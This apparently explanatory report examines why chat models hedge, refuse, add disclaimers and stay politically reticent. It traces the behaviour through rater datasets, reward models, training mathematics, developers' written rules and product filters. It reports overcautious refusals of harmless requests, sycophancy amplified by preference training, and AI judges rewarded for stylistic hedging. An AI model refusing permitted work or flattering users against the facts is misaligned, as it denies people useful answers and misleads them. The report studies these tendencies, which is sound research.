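Anthropic later told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. According to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, this instruction changed the ratings enough to narrow the gap in harmlessness scores between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

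### A mild preference against doubt

Zhou and colleagues found that 2023 models hedged too little, and looked for the cause in the stages of training, a reward model, and the ratings used to train that model.

The first comparison covered three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The base model, davinci, and the supervised fine-tuned model, text-davinci-002, both used uncertain wording more often than confident wording. text-davinci-003, which also had preference training, used confident wording more often than uncertain wording. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way. The OpenAI comparison is more informative because it includes a model with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the three models were separate commercial releases and may have differed in other ways.

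InstructGPT also had preference training, yet it hedged when asked about the pumpkin. The two findings are compatible, because a model could be overconfident on multiple-choice questions and still evasive about an open-ended question with several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues picked the pumpkin answer as a single example of a fault, while Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and mostly asked the models to state their confidence.

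Next, they tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant on 183 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". They followed each question with only the opening words of an answer, and tried about 30 different openings.

| Type of opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
| Confident | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Uncertain | "Perhaps it's" | −1.86 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain openings means raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

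The ratings used to train this reward model show only a mild preference against uncertain wording and none for confident wording. Zhou and colleagues searched the four datasets of ratings and found uncertain wording in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When one text was uncertain and the other plain, raters chose the uncertain one 9% less often. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

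The difference in scale may come from the test. The openings stop before naming a capital, so the reward model was scoring fragments rather than the complete answers it was trained on. Hedging is also less appropriate when naming a country's capital than when discussing many of the subjects in the datasets. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. But if even part of the gap is real, a reward model can greatly exaggerate its raters' preferences before it is used to train a chat model.

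The counts also don't show why raters rejected the uncertain texts. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, answers with uncertain wording were right much less often than answers with confident wording, so raters may have been rejecting the mistakes rather than the hedging. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its preferences may not reflect human choices.

### Preferences in seven datasets

Zhou and colleagues decided in advance which wording to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead used a method that automatically finds differences between answers, then tests which ones predict raters' choices. They applied it to seven widely used datasets in three steps.

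1. **Find the differences.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference with only a few features. Here it has 32 features and uses about four for each pair.
2. **Name them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". GPT-5 mini then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature.
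3. **Test them against the choices.** A regression estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning.

The regression is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·d)

where z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and d is the difference in their word counts. Including d separates the feature's effect from any preference for longer or shorter answers. The coefficient b shows the direction and strength of the preference.

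Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, which is A's average chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus A's average chance when B has more. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a change of −14 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time. The table shows the results for hedging and avoidance.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
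|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
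| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Raters for HH-RLHF, the dataset Anthropic collected for its early assistant, disliked deflection in general but preferred refusal when a request was violent or illegal. This fits Anthropic's explanation, which concerned only harmful inputs. A reward model trained on these ratings has to learn when raters prefer avoidance, and it could make two kinds of error. It might reward refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Or, as Movva and colleagues warn, it might teach a chat model to avoid expressing any uncertainty, which would make that model overconfident.

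Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also found that context matters in HH-RLHF. Ten reward models got better at predicting which answer raters chose when they were given extra information about each answer, including its length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, but combinations of features influenced the predictions.

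For PRISM, participants talked with 21 models and were encouraged to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked both answers that withheld an opinion and answers that asserted one. They preferred a neutral tone and, when they asked about abortion, substantive information (+11 points). Training on these choices would discourage disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal views" and encourage a fair account of several positions. Raters could therefore be part of the reason chat models describe a range of opinions when asked political questions, while also discouraging the refusals that people complain about.

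LMArena is a public website where users compare answers from two models. Its users' dislike of refusals is the largest effect in the table, and it extends to justified refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that models were correctly refusing toxic requests, that the other answer was often unsafe, and that users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

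Movva and colleagues then showed that these votes affect what a reward model learns. They trained one on the LMArena data, and it picked the safe answer in a standard benchmark 8.9% of the time. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned from the votes to score unsafe answers higher. When they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model, its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no loss in mathematics or following instructions.

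A public ranking of chat models is also based on these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. The scores of 16 out of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A company that wants to rank high therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less, whether or not it trains on the votes.

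### What the win rates leave out

All the changes in win rate are correlations. An answer that deflects usually contains less information, and raters may be responding to that. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure any feature causes the preference, but add that a model can learn a feature from the ratings even if it isn't the cause. If deflecting answers usually lose because they are unhelpful, a reward model may still learn to mark down every expression of doubt, including useful ones.

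Their regression also tests features one at a time, adjusting only for length, so each estimate can include the effects of other qualities that tend to appear with the feature. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 features together on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest. The two studies used different features and samples, but the comparison suggests that deflection alone may have an effect smaller than 14 points.

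The results don't cover hedges about plain facts either, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. In the 2026 conference version, they explain that raters of such questions may mostly be choosing the correct answer, and that their method probably can't detect correctness. Zhou and colleagues' work is therefore the better evidence on factual hedging, though it has difficulty separating doubt from error.

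A dataset can show what raters think of hedging or avoidance only if the answers they compare differ in these respects. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidate answers, with instructions to express diverse values, and the answers differ mainly in content. PRISM's answers often differ in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment therefore shows much less than PRISM about what raters think of avoidance.

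Developers often mix several datasets for preference training, but HH-RLHF and LMArena conflict on refusals. HH-RLHF raters favour refusing harmful requests, while LMArena voters penalise refusals of all kinds. The effect on a model could depend more on how much of each dataset is used than on any general human preference.

### Balanced or evasive?

Even the same person may rate a noncommittal answer inconsistently. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

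One participant scored a model's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either appropriately balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which impression was stronger at the time.

That is a guess about one person's reasons, and some of the variation is clearly noise. Another participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and that in 14 the participant had formed a preference on the spot. They looked only at cases with large differences, so these numbers don't show how often people change their minds about neutral answers.

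If such reversals are common, a standard reward model can't represent them, because it gives each answer only one score. A neutral answer would get a score between those for balance and evasion. A small change in the rating instructions could then change that score substantially by making one interpretation more prominent. Anthropic's instruction to prefer less evasive answers might work this way.

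Similarly, a refusal looks reasonable only to raters who think the request is harmful. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer's choice of whose ratings to keep could therefore affect which refusals get rewarded.

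### AI raters

Many developers now use AI models to judge some or all of their preference pairs, so AI raters' preferences matter too. The evidence about hedging is mixed.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether words expressing certainty or uncertainty change the verdicts of AI judges, including GPT-4o. All the judges tended to mark down answers with either kind of wording, but they penalized uncertainty more. The human ratings that Zhou and colleagues examined point in the same direction.

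A study of models that describe images found the opposite. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, rated answers from a pool of 12 models. To limit the effect of length, they used only pairs of answers whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges, such as "appears to be" and "possibly", which was 1.48 times the 1,794 in the rejected answers.

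Preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in how many hedges they contained. The gap was much smaller for the share of answers with at least one hedge, which was 60.6% among preferred answers and 55.5% among rejected ones.

GPT-4V might have preferred these answers for another reason, such as greater accuracy. To test this, Liang and colleagues took 96 answers from a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and rewrote them using fixed rules that added no new claims about the image. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", put "Based on the visual information in the image" at the start, and added a filler sentence at the end. Three recent models scored both versions.

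| AI judge | Original score | Rewritten score | Originals flagged for false details | Rewrites flagged for false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

All three judges gave significantly higher scores to the rewritten answers. The experiment shows that style affects these judges, but it can't isolate the effect of hedging, because the rewrites also had a new opening, a filler sentence and more words. The number of flagged answers fell by only one to three out of 96.

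Some of these hedges may deserve credit. The judges thought that more than half of the original answers contained false details, and a model that says "there appears to be a dog" when there is no dog is less wrong than one that states the dog as fact. A judge that rewards the hedge for this reason isn't necessarily being swayed by style. However, the rules added hedges to accurate claims as well as false ones, so the rewrites didn't help readers tell which details to doubt.

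Liang and colleagues then tested whether the preference would carry over to a model. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on pairs labelled from the AI ratings and counted the hedges in its answers to three sets of image questions before and after training.

| Question set | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
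| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

The model used 2.3 times as many hedges in total after training. This is direct evidence that preference training can increase hedging when hedged answers get higher ratings. The counts aren't adjusted for length, so longer answers could account for part of the rise.

The preference for hedging depended on how the researchers chose the better answer. Liang and colleagues also labelled pairs with their own score, which measures how closely an answer's content matches features the model detects in the image. By this score, preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges (3,032 and 2,977).

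The two studies of AI judges may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Someone who asks a question with a short, definite answer gains little from a needless "perhaps". In image description, a false detail is the main fault judges look for, and a hedge makes it less serious. An AI rater may therefore penalise hedges in one kind of training data and reward them in another. The difference may also come from the judges, which were from different generations, and neither study tested the same judges on both tasks.

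### How training amplifies a small preference

At its theoretical optimum, preference training reweights the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. A modest preference among raters can therefore greatly change how often the model gives an answer.

For a single prompt, divide the possible answers into hedged and plain ones. Let p be the starting model's probability of giving a hedged answer. For simplicity, suppose that every hedged answer gets the reward r₁ and every plain answer gets r₀. After training, the two groups have these relative weights:

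hedged: p · exp(r₁/β)
plain: (1 − p) · exp(r₀/β)

Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds of a hedged answer:

new odds = p/(1 − p) · exp((r₁ − r₀)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of hedging by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model hedges in 10% of its answers, or odds of 1 to 9, and hedged answers get a reward 0.5 higher than direct ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose the hedged answer about 62% of the time. If β is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the trained model hedges in about 45% of its answers. If the reward for hedged answers is 0.5 lower instead, the share falls to about 1.5%.

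The result depends heavily on β, as the table shows for the same starting rate of 10%.

| β | Share hedged if hedges lead by 0.5 | Share hedged if hedges trail by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.07% |

Two developers could therefore train on the same ratings and end up with very different models, though the ratings determine the direction of the change.

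A single dataset can also push different kinds of caution in opposite directions. In HH-RLHF, a change of 14 points in win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28. With β at 0.25, a model that started by refusing 10% of violent or illegal requests would end up refusing about 26%, and if it also started by deflecting 10% of ordinary questions, that share would fall to about 3.5%. These figures take the correlations at face value and assume that the reward model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

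Liang and colleagues' results fit this pattern reasonably well. The share of answers with a hedge rose by 19 points on AMBER and 44 points on MMHal-Bench, but the odds of a hedge rose by similar multiples, about 13-fold and 10-fold. The formula predicts similar multiples if the reward gap is about the same on both. The same calculation isn't possible for Object HalBench because its reported share is a rounded 100%. Two question sets are too few to confirm the theory, and any change in answer length would complicate the comparison.

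### From sycophancy to hedging

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result, which doesn't require every answer in a group to get the same reward. Let g be 1 if an answer shows a certain behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the rate of that behaviour changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average. Both are taken over the starting model's answers to the prompt. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have high values of exp(r/β), and less common if they tend to have low ones.

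For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the behaviour, so training doesn't change how often the behaviour appears. With the numbers from the hedging example, the theorem gives the same rise from 10% to 45%.

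It also shows that the average reward can be misleading. In an invented example, every plain answer scores 0. Nine in ten hedged answers are clumsy and score −0.25, while one in ten is tactful and scores 1, so hedged answers average −0.125. With β at 2.5, training lowers the share of hedged answers slightly, from 10% to 9.7%. With β at 0.25, the few tactful answers outweigh the clumsy ones, and the share rises to about 39%. Anyone relying on a survey of raters' average preferences would have predicted a fall in both cases.

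Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on questions where agreement scored higher than correction and decreased on questions where correction scored higher. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

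These experiments measured agreement with users, so the calculations for hedging only illustrate what the theory implies. A direct test would repeat the procedure with hedged and plain versions of the same answers. Zhou and colleagues' test of opening words is a rough version of the first step, and its result suggests that the reward model they used would reduce hedging.

Real training also departs from the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data and respond to many qualities at once. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because sycophancy is only one of several features the model rewards. Hedging could likewise become more common in answers where it accompanies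 something else raters like and less common where it replaces information they want.

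## How much of the behaviour comes from developers' written rules?

A chat model that won't give its opinion on abortion may be following an instruction its developer wrote. Anthropic has published one such instruction, from a set of first-person statements it has trained Claude on since early 2024. It describes Claude as generally happy to offer opinions, except on subjects such as abortion rights and gun control, where it gives information or different perspectives instead. Claude could learn to do this even if no rater preferred such answers.

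However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules now discourage several of the cautious habits that people blame on training, and the models don't always follow those rules.

### How a rule reaches an answer

A rule can affect a model's answers in six main ways.

| Route | How the rule takes effect | Type of training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to raters | People compare answers by the developer's standard | Preference training |
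| Example answers | Writers or other models follow the rule, and the chat model imitates them | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Automated graders | Another model scores answers against the rule | Preference training |
| Character training | Answers that fit a written trait earn a higher reward | Preference training, with the trait as the standard |
| System prompt | The model receives the rule before each conversation | None |
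| Outside filter | Separate software blocks a request or replaces an answer | None |

A developer's written rules can influence a model in several ways. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Claude's constitution both to generate training data and to rank responses. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The episode shows that training had stored text from the document in the model, but not that the model follows it.

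When developers use preference training to enforce a written rule, their preference can override the raters'. In the PRISM dataset, people gave lower ratings to answers that withheld an opinion on controversial topics, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.28. Suppose a model withholds its opinion in half of its answers, and β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.25. Training on those ratings alone would lower the share to about 25%. But if the developer also takes one point off every answer that gives an opinion, withholding one earns 0.72 more reward than giving one, and the share rises to about 95%. Comparing the model before and after this stage would correctly attribute the rise to preference training, but the developer's rule caused it, not the raters' preferences.

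DeepMind used explicit rules of this kind for Sparrow, a chat model it described two months before ChatGPT came out. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, split good behaviour into 23 rules and asked raters about individual rules as well as which answer they preferred. The rules barred Sparrow from pretending to be human and from claiming to have opinions or feelings. If Sparrow said it had a favourite film, raters had to mark the answer as a violation even if they liked it. "As an AI, I don't have opinions" complied with these rules, so DeepMind had a written reason to train that disclaimer into a model.

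### Anthropic's political traits

Anthropic's traits are the clearest case because the company has published both the wording and the training method. Suppose Claude writes three answers to "Should abortion be legal?" One argues that it should, another that it shouldn't, and the third explains both positions without choosing. Whether a person or a model does the scoring, the third answer earns the highest reward because it best fits the trait Anthropic wrote, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

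The wording gives Claude a reason to survey opinions when a user wants a verdict, but not to deny having opinions, since it describes Claude as happy to offer them on other subjects. This is consistent with DeTure's results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never denied having preferences when invited to choose a writing prompt.

Some of the traits are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's other aims. In one, Claude promises not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. Yet Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. A flyer against a president could fall under either rule. This may partly explain why Sonnet 4.5 refused some of the Oversight Board's requests for critical material. It can't explain why the model refused far more often when the requests were about places that punish criticism, because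 the trait applies equally to all countries.

Another trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A vague answer meets that standard as easily as a fair one, so a grader that applied only this trait could reward evasion. Anthropic also trains Claude to explain different perspectives with nuance, which should discourage evasion.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much difference the traits make, because the company's account doesn't compare Claude with and without them. Its political test can't show this either, because Claude's system prompt contained instructions for much the same behaviour.

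Businesses that use Claude through its API don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness, and can configure the model to reflect their own views. Researchers could also use the API to ask political questions with and without the system prompt. If Claude were still reticent without the prompt, the reticence would come from training, though not necessarily from the traits, since example answers or ordinary ratings could have taught the same habit.

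### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, the default behaviours listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* included taking an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* highlighted OpenAI's plan to explore how far models could learn directly from the document.

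Later versions include sample questions with approved and rejected answers. The table gives some from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of that October.

| User's message | Approved answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why standing up quickly causes dizziness | Gives the likely cause and explains when to see a doctor | Gives only a diagnosis |
| "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" | "Yes, of course they should!" | Calls the question complex, with many perspectives |
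| "Do you believe in affirmative action?" | Denies having an opinion and offers several perspectives | None listed |
| "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" | Describes the 1989 protests and massacre | Refuses, or gives a history of the square that omits them |
| "Are you conscious?" | Describes the debate and expresses uncertainty | A flat yes or a flat no |
| Feels sad and asks how the model is doing | Offers sympathy and a chance to talk | "I'm a large language model trained by OpenAI and I don't have feelings" |

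The last rejected answer closely resembles the formula ChatGPT repeated in 2022. OpenAI also rejected answers that refused to translate a question about cannabis into German or to roast a professor who had asked to be roasted. It told models not to avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive, arguing that silence favours the status quo.

For legal, medical and financial advice, however, OpenAI still required the model to say briefly that it isn't a professional, recommend consulting one, or do both. The approved answer about dizziness contains only the recommendation. Studies of medical answers in 2025 also found referrals more often than disclaimers. The rule may have contributed to this, but other companies' models behaved similarly, and the main studies tested their models before OpenAI published this version.

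OpenAI's approved answer about a gas leak includes the familiar disclaimer. It suggests leaving the house and calling the emergency services, "as I'm not a trained professional".

Several approved answers also cite unnamed sources. One, about why a company wants to buy another, begins "There are reports suggesting", and one about taxing the wealthy attributes the arguments to "proponents" and "opponents". OpenAI asked for reliable sources and, where appropriate, citations, but a model that imitated these answers would learn to attribute claims without naming anyone. This supports the idea that discouraging models from giving their own opinions also encourages vague attribution, though the answers are only sketches and may not be part of the training data.

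### Turning a rule about hedging into a score

OpenAI's rule on uncertainty shows that a rule's effect can depend heavily on how the developer applies it. The 2025 version ranks five outcomes for a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Suppose a grader gives these outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores are:

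confident answer: 4p
hedged answer: 3p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
no answer: 2

A confident answer scores best when p is above 0.5, and giving no answer scores best when p is below 0.5. Hedging at best ties, so training on these scores would never favour it.

If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the expected score for confidence falls to 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and hedging becomes the best choice whenever p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. Both scoring schemes follow OpenAI's ranking exactly, even though the original one discourages hedging. OpenAI told models to express doubt more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm, which has a similar effect to raising the penalty.

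### The current rules

OpenAI replaced that version in 2026. In August, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, which were the problem with InstructGPT's answer about eating socks. A larger revision followed in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model can now take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The revision's five core values are faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care.

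OpenAI also dropped most of its guidance on style, the part of the 2025 version that contained the rejected "I'm a large language model" answer. This doesn't necessarily bring the phrase back, since neither honesty nor care is a reason to recite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

*Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, gives more space to reasons than to rules. It says that excessive caution has real downsides and is not a safe default. Claude is meant to avoid refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, adding needless caveats and moralising when nobody asked. If it declines part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly delivering a weaker version.

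Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which rules out deliberate vagueness. On contested political questions, Claude should normally offer balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. But where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly, even if some people won't like them. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

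The two companies therefore ask their models to be similarly reticent but to use different disclaimers. In 2025, OpenAI approved "I don't have any opinions on that" as an answer about affirmative action. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. So two equally reticent models could differ in whether they claim to have opinions, because their developers chose different wording.

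Both documents describe how models should behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October revision, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's rules a "north star" and presents tests of how closely the company's models follow them.

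Some of the gaps between written rules and behaviour are large. OpenAI rejected flat denials of consciousness in October 2025, but in DeTure's questionnaires, GPT-5.1, which it released the following month, usually denied having experiences, though some of those denials may have been expressions of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Anthropic's constitution and still refused nearly all the harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. Anthropic is especially strict about biology, so a more specific rule may have taken priority over the general one.

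### Blocks on election questions

A refusal may come from a restriction the developer places on the product rather than from the model itself. In March 2024, Reuters reported that Google was stopping its chatbot Gemini from answering questions about elections in countries that were voting that year. When a user asked about the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Google could impose this restriction without changing any of the example answers or ratings used to train the model.

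To tell whether training or a filter made Gemini avoid politics that month, it would be better to compare the public chatbot with the same chat model running without the company's filters. A comparison with its base model wouldn't separate the two causes, because the base model would have had no such block. Filters can also cause refusals on other subjects, and one caused most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on a hard test of harmless requests.

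OpenAI likewise treats measures such as blocking specific requests as outside the scope of its Model Spec, partly because a model often lacks the context to decide. Disclaimers can also appear outside the answer. ChatGPT shows users a general reminder to check important facts, whatever the model writes. A developer can therefore remove warnings from the model's answers and still show one to every user, and a count of disclaimers in answers would miss it.

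### Government pressure for neutrality

US government contracts now give developers another reason to write rules about political answers. Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. One is "ideological neutrality", which means developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The other is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

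Companies can help show that they comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results. That makes documents such as the Model Spec useful for winning government business as well as for training. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to include the order's two principles in their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

The order covers what agencies buy and does not regulate what chatbots tell the public. A company that sells one model to both groups might still train it to a single standard, because maintaining two versions is expensive. Or it could keep the same model and use a different system prompt for government users.

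The order can't be the original cause of political reticence, because Anthropic began training Claude on its traits more than a year earlier and OpenAI had asked its models to be objective since May 2024. The order may have encouraged companies to measure neutrality and publish the results. State rules have a much more direct effect on Chinese models.

### How far does trained character carry over?

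Anthropic's trait lists abortion, gun control and a few other subjects. Whether it also affects answers about closing a high street to cars depends on how far the training generalises to situations it didn't cover.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older Claude models, measuring misbehaviour rather than hedging or political answers. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in such a situation. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

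Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. If the same is true of caveats, a developer who trains a model on a few hundred answers without "As an AI" might remove the phrase from answers to similar questions but not from other answers. Explaining why needless caveats are unhelpful might work more widely. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's new examples is that many have obvious answers, so they teach little about the difficult cases.

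Lindsey's more recent *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, December 2026) is less encouraging. It states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model.) This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows only that some kinds of training carry over.

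Political answers show signs of the same problem. The models in *Advising or Convincing?* were even-handed when they argued a case but not when they gave advice, and the chat version of Gemma in Osman and colleagues' study was neutral for some wordings of a question but not others. Narrow training would produce both results if developers had taught neutrality mainly through requests to discuss or argue about an issue. Neither study examined the training data, so this is only one possible explanation.

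Researchers could test whether explaining a rule helps a model apply it to new subjects by training three copies of the model. The first would learn from neutral answers about abortion and gun control, the second from the same answers with an explanation of why the model should be neutral, and the third from neither. They would then ask all three for advice on subjects that the training never mentioned, such as school vouchers or a town's traffic plan. If the explanation helps, the second copy should stay neutral more often than the first. If both behave like the third, then a rule about abortion mostly affects answers about abortion, and reluctance to take sides on other subjects must have another source.
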